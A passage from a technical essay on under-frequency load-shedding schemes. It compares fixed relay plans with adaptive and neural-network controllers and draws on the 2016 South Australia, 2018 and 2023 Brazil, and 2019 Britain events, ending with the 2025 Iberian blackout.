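The first stage should disconnect about 5% of demand in England and Wales. It disconnected about 930 MW when national demand was around 29 GW, or 3.2%. Scotland has no load in that stage, so the share in England and Wales was slightly higher, but still well short of 5%. If the relays had failed independently 4% of the time, the stage would have disconnected about 4.8%, and chance could not plausibly explain the gap between that and the actual share. The shortfall could also have arisen without faulty relays, because feeders that carry 5% of demand at the winter peak may carry a smaller share on an August afternoon, especially if there are solar panels on the roofs.

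The benefit to the grid was even smaller. The operator measured a drop in demand of only about 350 MW, so about 580 MW of small generation must have gone offline at about the same time. Some of it was probably on the feeders that the relays had just disconnected, and some may have tripped for other reasons. The frequency recovered because the reserves were covering most of the loss.

| First stage, 9 August 2019 | Approximate amount |
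|---|---|
| Planned: 5% of demand in England and Wales | 1,300 MW, if those regions had about 26 GW of the demand |
| Load disconnected | 930 MW |
| Net relief to the transmission grid | 350 MW |

The British dependability rule would not have detected this, because it counts the relays that trip, not the megawatts they remove. Local generation had made many relays less effective, a common-mode loss that can grow for years without any device breaking.

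### Software, remote settings and copied networks

Older schemes used a separate under-frequency relay, often one for a whole substation. *Operations and Maintenance Considerations for Underfrequency Relaying Design* (Atienza, 2011) describes an alternative that uses the digital relay already protecting each feeder against short circuits. One advantage, according to Atienza, an engineer at the relay manufacturer SEL, is that a failed relay then affects only one feeder.

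This change makes failures only slightly more independent. If each substation has five feeders, 1,000 feeders on shared relays behave like 200 independent units. The standard deviation is then 1.4 points instead of 0.6, but both are harmless. The software matters more, because a utility that standardizes on one model runs the same program on every feeder. A fault that appears only when the frequency falls unusually fast could go unnoticed for years in all of them, since ordinary short circuits do not run that part of the program.

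Some adaptive schemes require uniform relays. Manson and colleagues' central controller, for example, needs relays of the same model and generation. A utility that adopts it loses the protection that a mix of manufacturers provides, although its simple backup relays could still come from another manufacturer.

Remote access can let one mistake reach every substation. Atienza notes that utilities can program feeder relays to switch from one UFLS stage to another on a command from the control center, without anyone changing the relay settings. This is useful when solar power has reduced the load behind a stage, but one wrong command, a corrupted table of assignments or an intruder in the control network could reassign many relays at once.

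The harm from a bad command depends on what the link lets the control center change. If the control center can only choose among preset stages, a bad command may put too much load in one stage and too little in another, but the relays still act on local frequency. If it can change the thresholds, a bad command could disable the whole plan. Hydro-Québec's voltage scheme has the narrower kind of access.

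A command or shared defect that makes relays trip is more dangerous than one that keeps them from acting, because it can cause a blackout at any time. If every relay in a 48% plan tripped by mistake on a healthy 50 Hz grid with H = 5 s, the frequency would start to rise at 2.4 Hz per second and, unless something slowed it, would pass 51.5 Hz, the top of the normal operating range for European generators, in about 0.6 seconds. A shared defect that keeps relays from acting does harm only in an emergency. If emergencies come once in 20 years and the defect is present 1% of the time, the two coincide once in 2,000 years on average.

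There is still a reasonable case for communication links, because a relay that reports its own faults does not stay broken for years. NERC also allows longer test intervals for relays that monitor themselves and raise an alarm. Suppose monitoring cuts individual failures from 4% to 1%, but the link introduces a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing every relay. The average failure rate falls by almost three percentage points, but the link is still a bad choice for a last resort because the plan could already absorb the 4%. A better design uses a link that can carry reports out of the relay but no commands in.

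Copying a learned controller to every substation, as Yang and colleagues propose, keeps hardware failures independent but not errors in the controller itself. Each copy has its own hardware and uses its own measurements, so a dead battery or a cut cable still affects only one site. But the copies share the same weights, and frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid. If the controller responds wrongly to a particular pattern of falling frequency, most or all of the copies will receive that pattern and respond wrongly together. Differences between local readings, such as the swings just after a loss, would make some copies behave differently, but those differences are not designed to protect the grid.

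Training a different network for each substation would help less than it appears to. The networks would all learn from the same simulator, with the same assumptions about motors, generators and solar panels, and probably the same reward. Where the simulator is wrong, the networks are likely to be wrong in similar ways.

Fixed thresholds are also copied to every substation, so if engineers choose bad ones, all the relays follow them. But a shared fault is more likely to be noticed in a plan of six or ten thresholds, which another company's engineers can read and question, than in a network of the kind PNNL trained, which has tens of thousands of adjustable numbers.

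This also affects how to read published success rates. The British 96% counts shedding points, so a scheme that just meets it could still shed almost the whole plan every time. The 92% that Justin and Paternain report for their most cautious setting counts emergencies, and in the other 8% the controller as a whole fell short of its target. Adding substations that run the same neural network would not improve the 92% or add much evidence. When a thousand independent relays operate in one emergency, they provide a thousand observations of relay reliability, whereas a thousand copies of a network provide roughly one observation of whether the network was right.

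## Whether a scheme can be proved before it is needed

Last-resort schemes act so rarely that engineers must judge them mostly by simulations and tests. Operators cannot rehearse an emergency on a live grid, because disconnecting a quarter of its generation would create the danger the scheme is meant to guard against. The rules specify how much evidence is enough for a fixed plan. A scheme that uses more information needs more evidence.

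### What a fixed plan has to pass

Under NERC's standard, planners must simulate their UFLS program at least once every five years for each island they have identified, including one that takes in their whole region or interconnection. The simulation has to be dynamic, meaning that it follows frequency and voltage from moment to moment after the loss. For any deficit up to 25% of load, the program must meet two kinds of limit:

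- The frequency stays between a lower and an upper curve, which set how far it may stray and for how long. The test runs for 60 seconds or until the frequency settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz.
- The ratio of voltage to frequency at the larger generators and their transformers does not exceed 1.18 times normal for more than two seconds in total, or 1.10 times normal for more than 45 seconds.

The second limit protects equipment from the effects of load shedding. Lines that suddenly carry less power tend to raise the voltage, and high voltage at low frequency overheats the iron cores of generators and transformers. At 58.2 Hz the frequency is 3% below normal, so a voltage just 7% above normal raises the ratio of voltage to frequency, each as a fraction of its normal value, past 1.10.

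The words "up to" matter because the largest deficit is not always the hardest to handle. In a plan with 10% stages, ignoring reserves, a 20% deficit triggers two stages, which match it exactly. An 11% deficit can also trigger two stages, leaving a 9% surplus. Planners therefore have to check smaller deficits too, especially those just above a multiple of the stage size.

A fixed plan can be tested with a manageable number of simulations. In a model with a single frequency for the whole grid, the result depends mainly on the deficit and the inertia, so testing 25 deficits at ten values of inertia takes 250 runs per island. Checking the voltage limits requires a fuller model of the network, so each run takes longer, but the number of runs doesn't change.

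NERC also requires the simulation to include generators whose own protection would disconnect them early. Such early disconnections more than doubled Europe's shortfall in 2006. The requirement covers only generating units above 20 MVA (roughly 20 MW) and plants above 75 MVA, so a North American plan could pass its assessment even if its simulation left out small generators like those that tripped in Britain in 2019.

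Planners must update the data behind these simulations every year. If an island forms and its frequency falls below the first threshold, they have a year to assess how the relays and the scheme performed. If they find deficiencies, they must complete a new design assessment within two years of the event. Any corrective plan is due by the same deadline, but it includes its own schedule for changing the relays, so a scheme with a known fault can stay in service for more than two years.

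### Testing one relay

A simulation assumes that each relay operates as set, so the real devices have to be checked. In Europe, Article 47 of *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* requires transmission and distribution operators to test the under-frequency relays on their own installations, and each country decides how often.

The usual way to test such a relay is to feed it a false grid. A technician disconnects the relay from the substation's voltage measurement and connects it to a test set, which generates an artificial voltage at any chosen frequency. The test then runs roughly as follows:

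1. The technician applies normal voltage and frequency and confirms that the relay does not trip.
2. The technician lowers the frequency slowly and records the value at which the trip contact closes.
3. The technician drops the frequency suddenly to below the threshold and measures how long the contact takes to close.
4. The technician repeats the drop at a low voltage, to confirm that the relay blocks itself, and with a very brief dip, to confirm that it ignores one.

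The speed of the ramp in the second step affects the reading. The relay in the General Electric handbook waits for three cycles in a row below its threshold, a twentieth of a second, before it closes its contact. If the frequency falls at 0.5 Hz per second, a relay with a threshold of 59.3 Hz closes its contact at about 59.27 Hz. At a tenth of that speed, it closes only about 0.003 Hz below the threshold. Opening the breaker would cut off customers, so these steps leave it closed, and it needs a separate check.

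Four steps are enough because the relay's rule is simple. It trips if the frequency stays below a set value for a set number of cycles while the voltage is above its own set value. If it trips at 59.29 Hz and not at 59.31 Hz, it will also trip at 58 Hz, so nobody needs to test every value in between. The threshold, delay, blocking voltage and feeder name fit on one line of a settings sheet. NERC accepts spreadsheets of relay settings, and of the load behind each relay, as evidence that a utility has carried out its part of the plan.

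Engineers can infer from a few tests how a relay will respond to all other inputs only if its software follows the rule. A test with a smooth artificial voltage would miss a programming error that appears only when the waveform is distorted, and identical relays would share that error. Still, the engineer knows what the relay should do for every input and can therefore recognize a wrong response.

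### How the number of cases grows

An adaptive relay that calculates the deficit from RoCoF depends on estimates, so its tests have to cover errors in them. If the relay sheds exactly the deficit it calculates, the earlier formula gives

load shed = deficit × (H set / H true) × (1 + error in RoCoF)

Suppose the true deficit is 25% and engineers have set the relay for H = 5 s when the true value is 3 s. The relay sheds 41.7% of load. If it also reads RoCoF 20% too high, it sheds 50%, twice the deficit. The RoCoF error alone would make it shed only 30%. Because the errors multiply, testing them one at a time would miss the 50% result.

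Combining ten possible errors in H with ten in RoCoF raises the number of runs per island from 250 to 25,000. A computer can manage that with a simple model, but the device also becomes harder to test. The relay's response depends on the path the frequency took, so a slow ramp is no longer enough. The technician has to play back whole events, including their swings and sudden voltage changes. When Jones and colleagues did this, they found a timing error that was not in their simulation.

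A central controller can be wrong because its data are missing or late. The controller at the two Saudi plants works from 19 readings, one for each turbine and motor. If each can be current, late or missing, there are more than a billion combinations (3¹⁹). Engineers can test the 38 cases in which one reading is late or missing, and the 684 in which two are, but one cut cable or failed network switch can remove a dozen readings at once.

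A late reading can do more harm than a missing one, because a controller can detect a gap more easily than an old value. Suppose the loss of a turbine calls for 30 MW of shedding, and the controller picks two motors of 15 MW each. If one of them stopped half a second earlier but the controller's latest reading still shows it running, the command to stop it changes nothing, and only 15 MW is shed. Designers can timestamp every reading and reject old ones, but then they also have to test what the controller does without the rejected readings.

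Event-based schemes also require engineers to think of each event beforehand. Ten events cover the Saudi plants. The 68-bus model that Justin and Paternain used has 86 lines, so there are 86 ways to lose one line, 3,655 ways to lose two and 102,340 ways to lose three, even without varying the demand or adding generator failures. Engineers have to select from these, and the selection goes out of date as the grid grows. In northeastern Brazil, the rapid growth of wind farms required both new transmission lines and a new remedial action scheme, according to *The Largest RAS in Brazil Increases Power Transfer While Preserving System Stability* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2024).

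### Brazil, 21 March 2018

In Brazil's blackout of March 2018, a special scheme did not act but local relays did. Instituto Acende Brasil's *Programa Energia Transparente* (2018) describes the event, drawing on the analysis by the national grid operator, ONS. At 3:48 p.m. a breaker at the Xingu substation, in the northern state of Pará, opened because its overcurrent protection was set wrongly. This interrupted a flow of nearly 4,000 MW, an ordinary operating level.

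The north of the country now had far more generation than it could use, mainly from the Belo Monte hydroelectric plant. A special protection scheme should have disconnected part of that plant but did not, which Instituto Acende Brasil attributes to a failure in the revision of the scheme's logic. The frequency in the north climbed to 70 Hz and the region blacked out. The northeast, cut off from the north, was short of generation. Its under-frequency relays operated in five stages but could not restore the balance.

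In the south, southeast and center-west, the same kind of relay cut 3,665 MW, about 6.4% of the load there, and the other customers kept their supply.

| Region | Load interrupted | Time to full restoration |
|---|---|---|
| North | 5,750 MW | 2 hours 3 minutes |
| Northeast | 12,320 MW | 6 hours 3 minutes |
| South | 1,084 MW | 10 minutes |
| Southeast and center-west | 2,581 MW | 10 minutes |

The relays in the south responded to low frequency regardless of its cause, while the special scheme depended on logic that had to be right for the particular event at Xingu. The institute does not specify which condition the logic mishandled, so the case is clearer evidence of untested logic than of a missing entry on a list. An operator would have trouble telling the two problems apart in advance, since both stay hidden until the event happens.

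A wrong setting on an ordinary overcurrent device started the blackout, which shows that simple protection can fail too. The setting did not match the specified design, so comparing two documents could have caught the error. A short settings sheet makes that check easy, but someone still has to do it. The energy minister, quoted in The Express Tribune the next day, said the line was new and had not yet run at full capacity. That is probably why normal operation had not exposed the error sooner.

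Brazil's local shedding did better in a later disturbance that began with a fire in a reactor (a coil that helps control voltage). Canal Solar, a Brazilian energy news site, quotes ONS as saying that the scheme controlled the low frequency in three regions. Customers there had power again within two hours.

### What a verifier proves about a neural network

Nobody can read a trained network like a settings sheet. However, a program called a formal verifier can establish facts about it that hold for every input in a set, including all those that nobody has tried. The statement it tries to prove is

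f(x) ∈ F for every x in X

where f is the network, X is the set of inputs and F is the set of acceptable outputs.

A toy controller with two units shows how such a proof works. Its input x is the drop in frequency, anywhere from 0 to 2 Hz, and it sheds this percentage of load:

load shed = 10 × max(0, x − 1) − 10 × max(0, x − 1.5)

Each "max" is one unit of the network, which stays at zero until the number inside it is positive. Suppose engineers want proof that the controller never sheds more than 5%. A quick method bounds each unit separately. The first term is at most 10 and the second subtracts at least 0, so this method shows only that the controller sheds at most 10%, which is too loose to prove the 5% limit. A more exact method considers the second unit's two states separately. If the unit is off, x is at most 1.5 and the first term is at most 5. If it is on, the difference between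 the terms is exactly 5. This proves the limit for every x in the range without testing sample values.

Verification is difficult because each unit can be on or off, so the number of possible patterns doubles with every unit. PNNL's load-shedding network has 512 units in its inner layers, which allows 2⁵¹² patterns. Practical verifiers use the quick bounds to rule out most patterns and split only the ones that remain.

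In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) presented what they believed to be the first framework for verifying neural networks in power systems. They turned the neural network into an optimization problem, using variables that can only be 0 or 1 to represent whether units are off or on. Their method finds the range of grid conditions that the neural network labels safe or unsafe, and searches for adversarial examples, small changes to an input that make the network give a wrong answer.

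*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) examined neural networks that choose how much each power station should produce. It calculated the largest violation of the grid's limits that a network could cause. This guaranteed worst case was up to ten times larger than the worst violation that conventional methods had found. This is a strong reason to be cautious about success rates from sampled tests, including those of learned emergency controllers.

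The worst cases lay at the edges of the training input range, and Venzke and colleagues could reduce them by training on a wider range than the one they certified. This is a practical remedy for ordinary operation. It helps less with a last-resort defense, because engineers would have to know how far from normal conditions the emergency will be before they could train beyond it.

The largest grids with such proofs have grown about fivefold in six years.

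| Work | Largest grid | What the verifier bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) | 162 buses | Conditions that the network labels safe or unsafe |
| Venzke and colleagues (2020) | 300 buses | Violations of limits and excess cost, when the network sets the power stations |
| Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* | 793 buses | Voltages, line currents and generator output |

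Giraud and colleagues describe their work as the first complete verification of all operating limits for large networks of this type. Verification here means proving a figure for the worst violation, not proving that the violation is zero. Training the network to reduce that figure lowered it substantially, but some of the worst-case violations remained significant.

Proofs for emergency control would be harder. Giraud and colleagues check a steady state, in which simple formulas give the voltages and currents from the neural network's output. They compared this with a design in which the network sets only the power stations and a separate program works out the rest of the grid. Standard verifiers cannot handle that program because it finds its answer by repeated trial. A simulated collapse presents the same obstacle, since a computer calculates it in steps of a few milliseconds. A verifier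 can therefore bound the commands a load-shedding network will send far more easily than the resulting frequency.

Two papers come closer to the emergency itself. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses a neural network to judge whether a disturbed grid will settle. The check is rigorous for small grids but relies on samples for medium ones, and the paper treats the two together as making a guarantee "almost assured". *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) searches for the conditions in which a neural network that decides which lines to switch off would cause the most load shedding. The true worst case is at least as bad as the one the search finds, and may be worse.

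Proofs about a controller's commands alone would still be useful. Engineers could, for example, use a verifier to try to prove that PNNL's controller never sheds load while all eight of its voltage readings are normal. Its network is probably small enough for this, and a proof would settle one part of the controller's security, which no number of simulations could do.

Such a proof would not show that the simulator used in training matches the grid. On 15 August 2023, another Brazilian blackout interrupted about 23,368 MW, according to the operator's final report as cited by Canal Solar. A statement quoted by Brasil de Fato says that ONS, the operator, could reproduce the disturbance in simulation only with information that companies supplied afterwards. The companies' equipment had performed differently in the field from what they had declared. A consultant told Canal Solar that anyone who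 cannot reproduce what happened cannot plan the operation of the grid. A proof certifying a controller against the earlier model would have been valid, but the grid would still have behaved in a way the proof did not cover.

### Learned controllers outside their training conditions

A proof covers only a chosen set of inputs, so it is important to know how a controller performs in conditions it did not train on. Published tests of learned load shedding vary some conditions and hold others fixed.

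| Controller | What the tests changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, voltage | Most fault locations, all load levels, slightly longer faults, motor settings wrong by 10% | Grid and type of fault |
| Lai and colleagues, frequency | Fault locations, and loads from 90 to 110% of normal | Test grid |
| Justin and Paternain, frequency | A quarter of the buses without measurements | Ranges of load and generation, kind of fault |

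The tests by Huang and colleagues are the most demanding of these, and the only ones in which the simulator was deliberately wrong. Their controller scored higher than the relays in 92% of the 462 cases that needed shedding, but not in the other 37 or so. They knew where the motor settings differed and by how much, whereas the operator in Brazil in 2023 did not know which of its assumptions were wrong until after the blackout.

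Even a perfect score would prove less than it seems to. If a controller fails with probability p in each emergency, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

Running 960 tests without a failure would support a claim that the controller fails in fewer than about 0.3% of emergencies. Supporting a claim of fewer than one in 10,000 would take 30,000 tests without a failure. Either claim would apply only to emergencies drawn in the same way as the tests. Tests drawn at random from a list of short circuits would not cover an event like the one in Brazil in 2018, when a breaker was set wrongly and a special protection scheme then did not act.

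### Fixed plans also rely on simulation

Supporters of learned control can fairly reply that nobody has proved a fixed plan on a live grid either. NERC's assessment is a simulation, and ENTSO-E tested its European settings on a simplified model checked against a single real event. Errors in the Brazilian operator's models would have affected its studies of fixed relays too. A learned controller with frozen weights is also as deterministic as a relay, and engineers can test the finished device by playing recorded events to it.

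A wrong assumption in a simulation can change the outcome much less for a fixed plan than for an adaptive relay. Suppose engineers simulate the first section's plan, which has 5% stages, for a 10% deficit with H = 5 s, but the true value is 3 s. The frequency stops falling at about 48.74 Hz instead of 48.76 Hz, and the relays shed 10% either way. With the same error, the adaptive relay sheds 16.7%. The fixed plan has less margin when the deficit is very large, as in the case with a 30% deficit and slow breakers. For a learned controller, nobody can work out the effect of an error on paper, so engineers would have to repeat the simulations with each assumption changed.

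Plans with few settings and generous margins have this advantage, and optimization can erode it. The settings in the Vermont study improved most when the model included the locations of solar panels, so errors in those locations could undo much of the benefit.

Fixed plans also have a small record of use in real events, some of which have contradicted the simulations. In Britain in 2019, for example, the first stage of load shedding gave the grid far less relief than planned. Engineers can respond by moving feeders between stages or changing a threshold. They then have to simulate the plan again, but tests of the relays they did not change remain valid. Retraining a neural network can change its response to every input, so tests and proofs of the old version do not carry over to the new one.

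## What a fixed rule costs and where it fails

Engineers must set a fixed plan before they know how much generation will fail, so it usually cuts more or less load than an emergency needs. Emergencies can also occur that the plan's designers did not anticipate. ENTSO-E's engineers measured the mismatch between load cut and load needed in 2014 by simulating the same losses under sixteen plans. The best evidence on unanticipated emergencies comes from blackouts in Australia, Spain and Portugal.

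### ENTSO-E's comparison of sixteen plans

ENTSO-E's 2014 study models Continental Europe with a single frequency and no lines or voltages. In the model, wind and solar plants are separate blocks that disconnect at their own frequencies, and the grid's inertia falls as their output rises. ENTSO-E simulated loads of 440 GW and 220 GW, each with and without wind and solar power. In the most demanding case, conventional plants supplied only 50 of the 220 GW.

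On each grid, they removed generation equal to 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% of load. One of the sixteen plans combined the national settings then in force. The other fifteen started at 49 Hz, had four to ten steps, and would cut a total of 20 to 60% of load if every step operated.

The engineers accepted a result if the frequency was between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz 40 seconds after the loss and had stayed below 50.2 Hz until then. They called it critical if the frequency settled outside that range but between 49.2 and 50.2 Hz, or if it reached 50.2 Hz before settling. A critical result is tolerable in an emergency but may need further shedding or more generation. They rejected anything worse. The table gives eight of the plans.

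| Plan | Total load cut | Without wind and solar | With wind and solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| National settings combined | 48% | Too high after losses up to 10%, too low after 30 to 40% | Worse after small losses, better after large ones |
| Four steps of 12.5% | 50% | Too high in every peak-load case | Slightly lower, still too high |
| Six steps rising from 2 to 10% | 40% | Acceptable at peak load for losses of 10% or more, not for smaller ones | Little change |
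| Six steps falling from 10 to 2% | 40% | Acceptable only for losses of 10 to 20% | Those cases fail too |
| Eight steps of 5% | 40% | Acceptable for all losses | Critical in most cases |
| Ten steps of 4% | 40% | Good, especially at low load, but short after a 40% loss | Better at peak load |
| Ten steps of 5% | 50% | Acceptable for all losses | Critical |
| Ten steps of 6% | 60% | Mostly too high | Still not acceptable |

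The discussion of the results treats 40% as the largest loss, so "all losses" in the table means losses up to that size.

A fixed first step can cut too much load or too little. After a 5% loss, a first step of 12.5% cuts 7.5% of load more than necessary, or 33 GW on the 440 GW grid. By the study's figures for reserves and motor demand, a 2% cut after the same loss can leave the frequency stuck near 48.85 Hz, just above the threshold for the next step. Plans that begin with a large step and taper off cut too much after small losses, which ENTSO-E considers much more probable than large ones. The engineers therefore recommended equal steps.

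ENTSO-E based its recommendation to cut a total of 40 to 50% of load on the same simulations. The suggested maximum is ten steps, because relays can misread the frequency by 0.03 Hz and the steps should be at least 0.1 Hz apart. The minimum of six is a compromise with what national operators could put into practice. Six equal steps would each cut about 7 to 8% of load, which is more than the steps in any of the three plans that did best.

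Adding wind and solar power made some plans perform worse and others better. Both plans with 5% steps went from acceptable to mostly critical, but the plan with ten 4% steps did better at peak load, and so did a plan with 6.25% steps that had overshot without wind and solar. This is probably because plants that disconnect at low frequency add to the deficit. The larger deficit offsets the excess when a plan cuts too much load, but it means a well-sized plan no longer cuts enough.

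### Why a plan for every loss is best for none

If engineers knew that the next emergency would be a 20% deficit, they would cut 20% of load in one block at 49.0 Hz instead of using eight steps of 5%. The table compares the two schemes, assuming, as in the earlier examples, a 50 Hz grid with H = 5 s, breakers that open 0.15 seconds after the threshold is reached, and no reserves.

| Deficit | One block of 20% | Eight steps of 5% |
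|---|---|---|
| 5% | Cuts 20%; frequency then rises past 51.5 Hz in about 3.4 seconds | Cuts 5%; fall stops at 48.96 Hz |
| 20% | Cuts 20%; fall stops at 48.85 Hz | Cuts 20%; fall stops at 48.57 Hz |
| 40% | Cuts 20%; frequency falls past 47.5 Hz | Cuts 40%; fall stops at about 48.06 Hz |

The single block is better for the loss it was designed for but causes a second emergency after a much smaller or larger one. The eight steps work in all three cases, but after the 20% loss they let the frequency fall almost 0.3 Hz further than necessary. For any loss that engineers could know in advance, a single block of the right size would always stop the fall sooner.

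The eight steps also look better in ENTSO-E's results than they would against losses of any size, because every loss in the study except the 1% case is a multiple of 5%, which steps of 5% can match exactly. A 12% loss would trigger two steps, leaving a deficit of 2%. Europe's 3,000 MW of primary reserve covers 0.7% of a 440 GW load. The other 1.3% has to come from motor demand, which falls by 2% per hertz, so the frequency settles about 0.65 Hz below normal, at 49.35 Hz. A 14% loss would trigger three steps, leaving a surplus of 1% and a frequency of nearly 50.2 Hz. Both frequencies are critical by ENTSO-E's limits. Ten steps of 4% also did well without matching most of the losses, so the choice of test cases explains only part of the result.

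Suppose a fixed plan always cuts 5% of the grid's load unnecessarily, and those customers wait an hour for their power. The lost energy equals 0.05 hours of the grid's total demand. A ten-hour blackout of the whole grid loses 10 hours of demand, 200 times as much. The waste is therefore worth accepting if the fixed plan lowers the chance of such a blackout by more than half a percentage point per emergency, compared with a more precise plan.

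This calculation favors plans that cut a lot of load, but it omits the danger of the resulting surplus of generation. In ENTSO-E's simulations, the plans that could cut 60% of load failed mainly because the frequency ended too high. Inconvenience to customers is therefore a fairly weak objection to a fixed plan, but the risk that a surplus will make generators disconnect is a strong one, and it grows as inertia falls.

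### South Australia, September 2016

South Australia's relays had a good record before 2016. The state had unexpectedly lost the Heywood interconnector, its main connection to the rest of the eastern grid, six times in 17 years, according to the Australian operator's final report as quoted in *AEMO releases final report into SA* (2017). Shine, a Chinese news site, reports that load shedding had successfully managed the fall in frequency after earlier failures of the link.

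On 28 September 2016, tornadoes brought down high-voltage lines in South Australia, and the resulting faults led to the loss of the Heywood interconnector. The operator compared the event with three earlier separations and found that the main difference was lower inertia, because fewer synchronous generators were running. The frequency fell faster than the load-shedding scheme could handle, and the whole state lost power. The operator concluded that collapse was inevitable once the state was cut off from the rest of the grid.

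The arithmetic supports that conclusion. At the peak rate of about 6 Hz per second, the frequency drops 1.2 Hz in the 0.2 seconds that a relay and breaker typically need to act. Starting the relays half a hertz higher would have gained less than a tenth of a second. The state had also lost nearly half its supply, more than a plan can cover without shedding too much load after smaller losses.

"Inevitable" applies to the grid as it was that afternoon, and planners had some warning of its condition. Seven months earlier, AEMO and ElectraNet, which owns the state's transmission lines, had reported in *Renewable Energy Integration in South Australia* (2016) that the withdrawal of synchronous generators and the growth of wind and rooftop solar were making the grid more prone to rapid changes in frequency.

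A deficit can also be too large for the load-shedding plan on a grid with conventional plants nearby. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how a broken wire on a 400 kV line, an unexpected drop in generation and an overloaded 220 kV line cut off part of the country. The shedding relays there could not stop the fall in frequency, and the area collapsed immediately.

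### Iberia in 2021 and 2025

Spain and Portugal connect to the rest of Europe through a few lines across the Pyrenees. On 24 July 2021, a wildfire in southern France knocked out an important line, and the other connections tripped soon afterwards. The peninsula had been importing power, so the sudden shortage pulled its frequency down to about 48.7 Hz. Pumps and the first stages of customer load disconnected, which helped stop the fall more than 1 Hz above the level at which generators may disconnect. The operators reconnected the peninsula to France about half an hour later.

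Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) is designed for this kind of emergency. The peninsula was short of power, so the frequency fell, but slowly enough for the breakers to act. On 28 April 2025, the same kind of scheme operated in the same place, but more than 50 million people across the whole peninsula lost power.

#### How the collapse began

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the blackout the first event of its kind in Europe. ENTSO-E's expert panel attributed it to many interacting factors, with voltage the central one. Spain had enough power that morning and was exporting about 5 GW, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the panel's final report.

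Reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth to maintain electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work, caused the voltage rise. Too much of it raises the voltage, so some generators, and coils called shunt reactors, absorb it. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so when a plant reduced its output, it absorbed less and the voltage rose.

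From 12:32 p.m. the process fed on itself:

1. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rose.
2. The higher voltage tripped a transformer near Granada, which disconnected 355 MW of generation.
3. That generation stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further, and 727 MW near Badajoz disconnected.
4. Within two seconds, another 928 MW disconnected in several regions.

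Including smaller losses, the grid lost more than 2.5 GW in 78 seconds. Protection at some of the plants acted at voltages below the limits in the rules.

UFLS relays had almost nothing to respond to during most of this time. As long as Spain stayed in step with the rest of Europe, generators across the continent shared the 2.5 GW loss, which is small for a grid of that size. At 12:33:19, the Iberian generators began to fall out of step with the others, and the frequency on the peninsula dropped. According to the timeline in *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, the frequency fell below 48.0 Hz within about three seconds, passing through the entire mandatory range of the shedding plan. The alternating-current lines to France opened at 12:33:21.

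#### Whether the relays worked

According to Power Magazine, the expert panel found that the load-shedding schemes in Spain and Portugal activated as designed and met the requirements. A chapter of the final report, reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), records that pumps and distribution load disconnected in both countries, as did industrial customers in Portugal.

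The evidence is less complete for individual feeders. Soon after the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish transmission operator, reported that load shedding on its own grid had operated correctly but that it lacked the information to assess shedding in the distribution networks, where most ordinary customers connect. The panel's finding is therefore better evidence that the scheme acted than of how many megawatts each stage removed.

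#### Why shedding did not save the system

ENTSO-E's press briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), attribute the blackout to overvoltage. Disconnecting customers can balance supply and demand, but it does not keep a generator running when the generator's own protection has detected too high a voltage. Each block of load the relays disconnected made up for some of the lost generation, while more generators disconnected.

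More inertia would not have prevented the Iberian collapse either. The panel's simulations showed that Iberia would still have fallen out of step, because the loss of so many generators weakened the forces that hold the two grids together. They also showed that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. In South Australia, by contrast, low inertia was the main difference from earlier events that the relays had handled.

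The event counted as a blackout on Europe's official incident scale, but the overvoltage in Spain that led to it did not count as a violation, because the voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds and the scale's threshold is 30. The fall in frequency was also too brief to qualify for a higher level.

#### Whether shedding made the voltage worse

Shedding probably raised the voltage, though nobody has published a reliable figure for how much. The mechanism is well understood. A lightly loaded transmission line produces reactive power, and a heavily loaded one consumes it. Neglecting losses, a line's net output is roughly

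net reactive power = Q₀ × (1 − (P / P₀)²)

where P is the power it carries, Q₀ is its reactive output with no load, and P₀ is the load at which production and consumption cancel. Suppose Q₀ is 120 units and P₀ is 500 MW. At 400 MW, the line puts out about 43 units. If load shedding halves the flow to 200 MW, it puts out about 101. On a grid that already has too much reactive power, this pushes the voltage up. The customers who lose their supply also stop absorbing any reactive power themselves.

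EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) states that on grids with poor voltage control and high voltage, shedding tends to make the overvoltage worse and speed up the collapse. EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, presents this as a lesson from other grids, not as a finding about 28 April. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish utilities whose generators were part of the event, paid for the review. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems carried a more cautious version, that shedding "may have even contributed to overvoltage" by unloading lines.

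The cause tree in ENTSO-E's slides includes a further loss of reactive power absorption by load and generators, but does not list load shedding separately. Shedding could have hastened the collapse but did not start it, because more than 2.5 GW of generation had disconnected before the frequency was low enough for the relays to act.

Switching shunt reactors automatically might have helped. At 12:32, about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was connected. Operators had disconnected some reactors earlier, when oscillations lowered the voltage, and had to reconnect them by hand, which took too long. According to EPRI, the French operator RTE switches about half of such equipment automatically. In Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched in quick succession during a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse. These schemes use local controllers, so automatic switching in Spain could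 have been as simple and local as the defense that failed.

### Feeders that export power in Great Britain

The relays in Spain responded to the wrong problem, but even relays that respond to the right one can disconnect too many generators along with the customers. *Impact of Low Inertia and High Distributed Generation*, a 2021 University of Strathclyde study by Gordon, McGarry and colleagues, models this case for the British scheme, which has nine stages between 48.8 and 47.8 Hz and can cut 60% of demand in England and Wales and 40% in Scotland.

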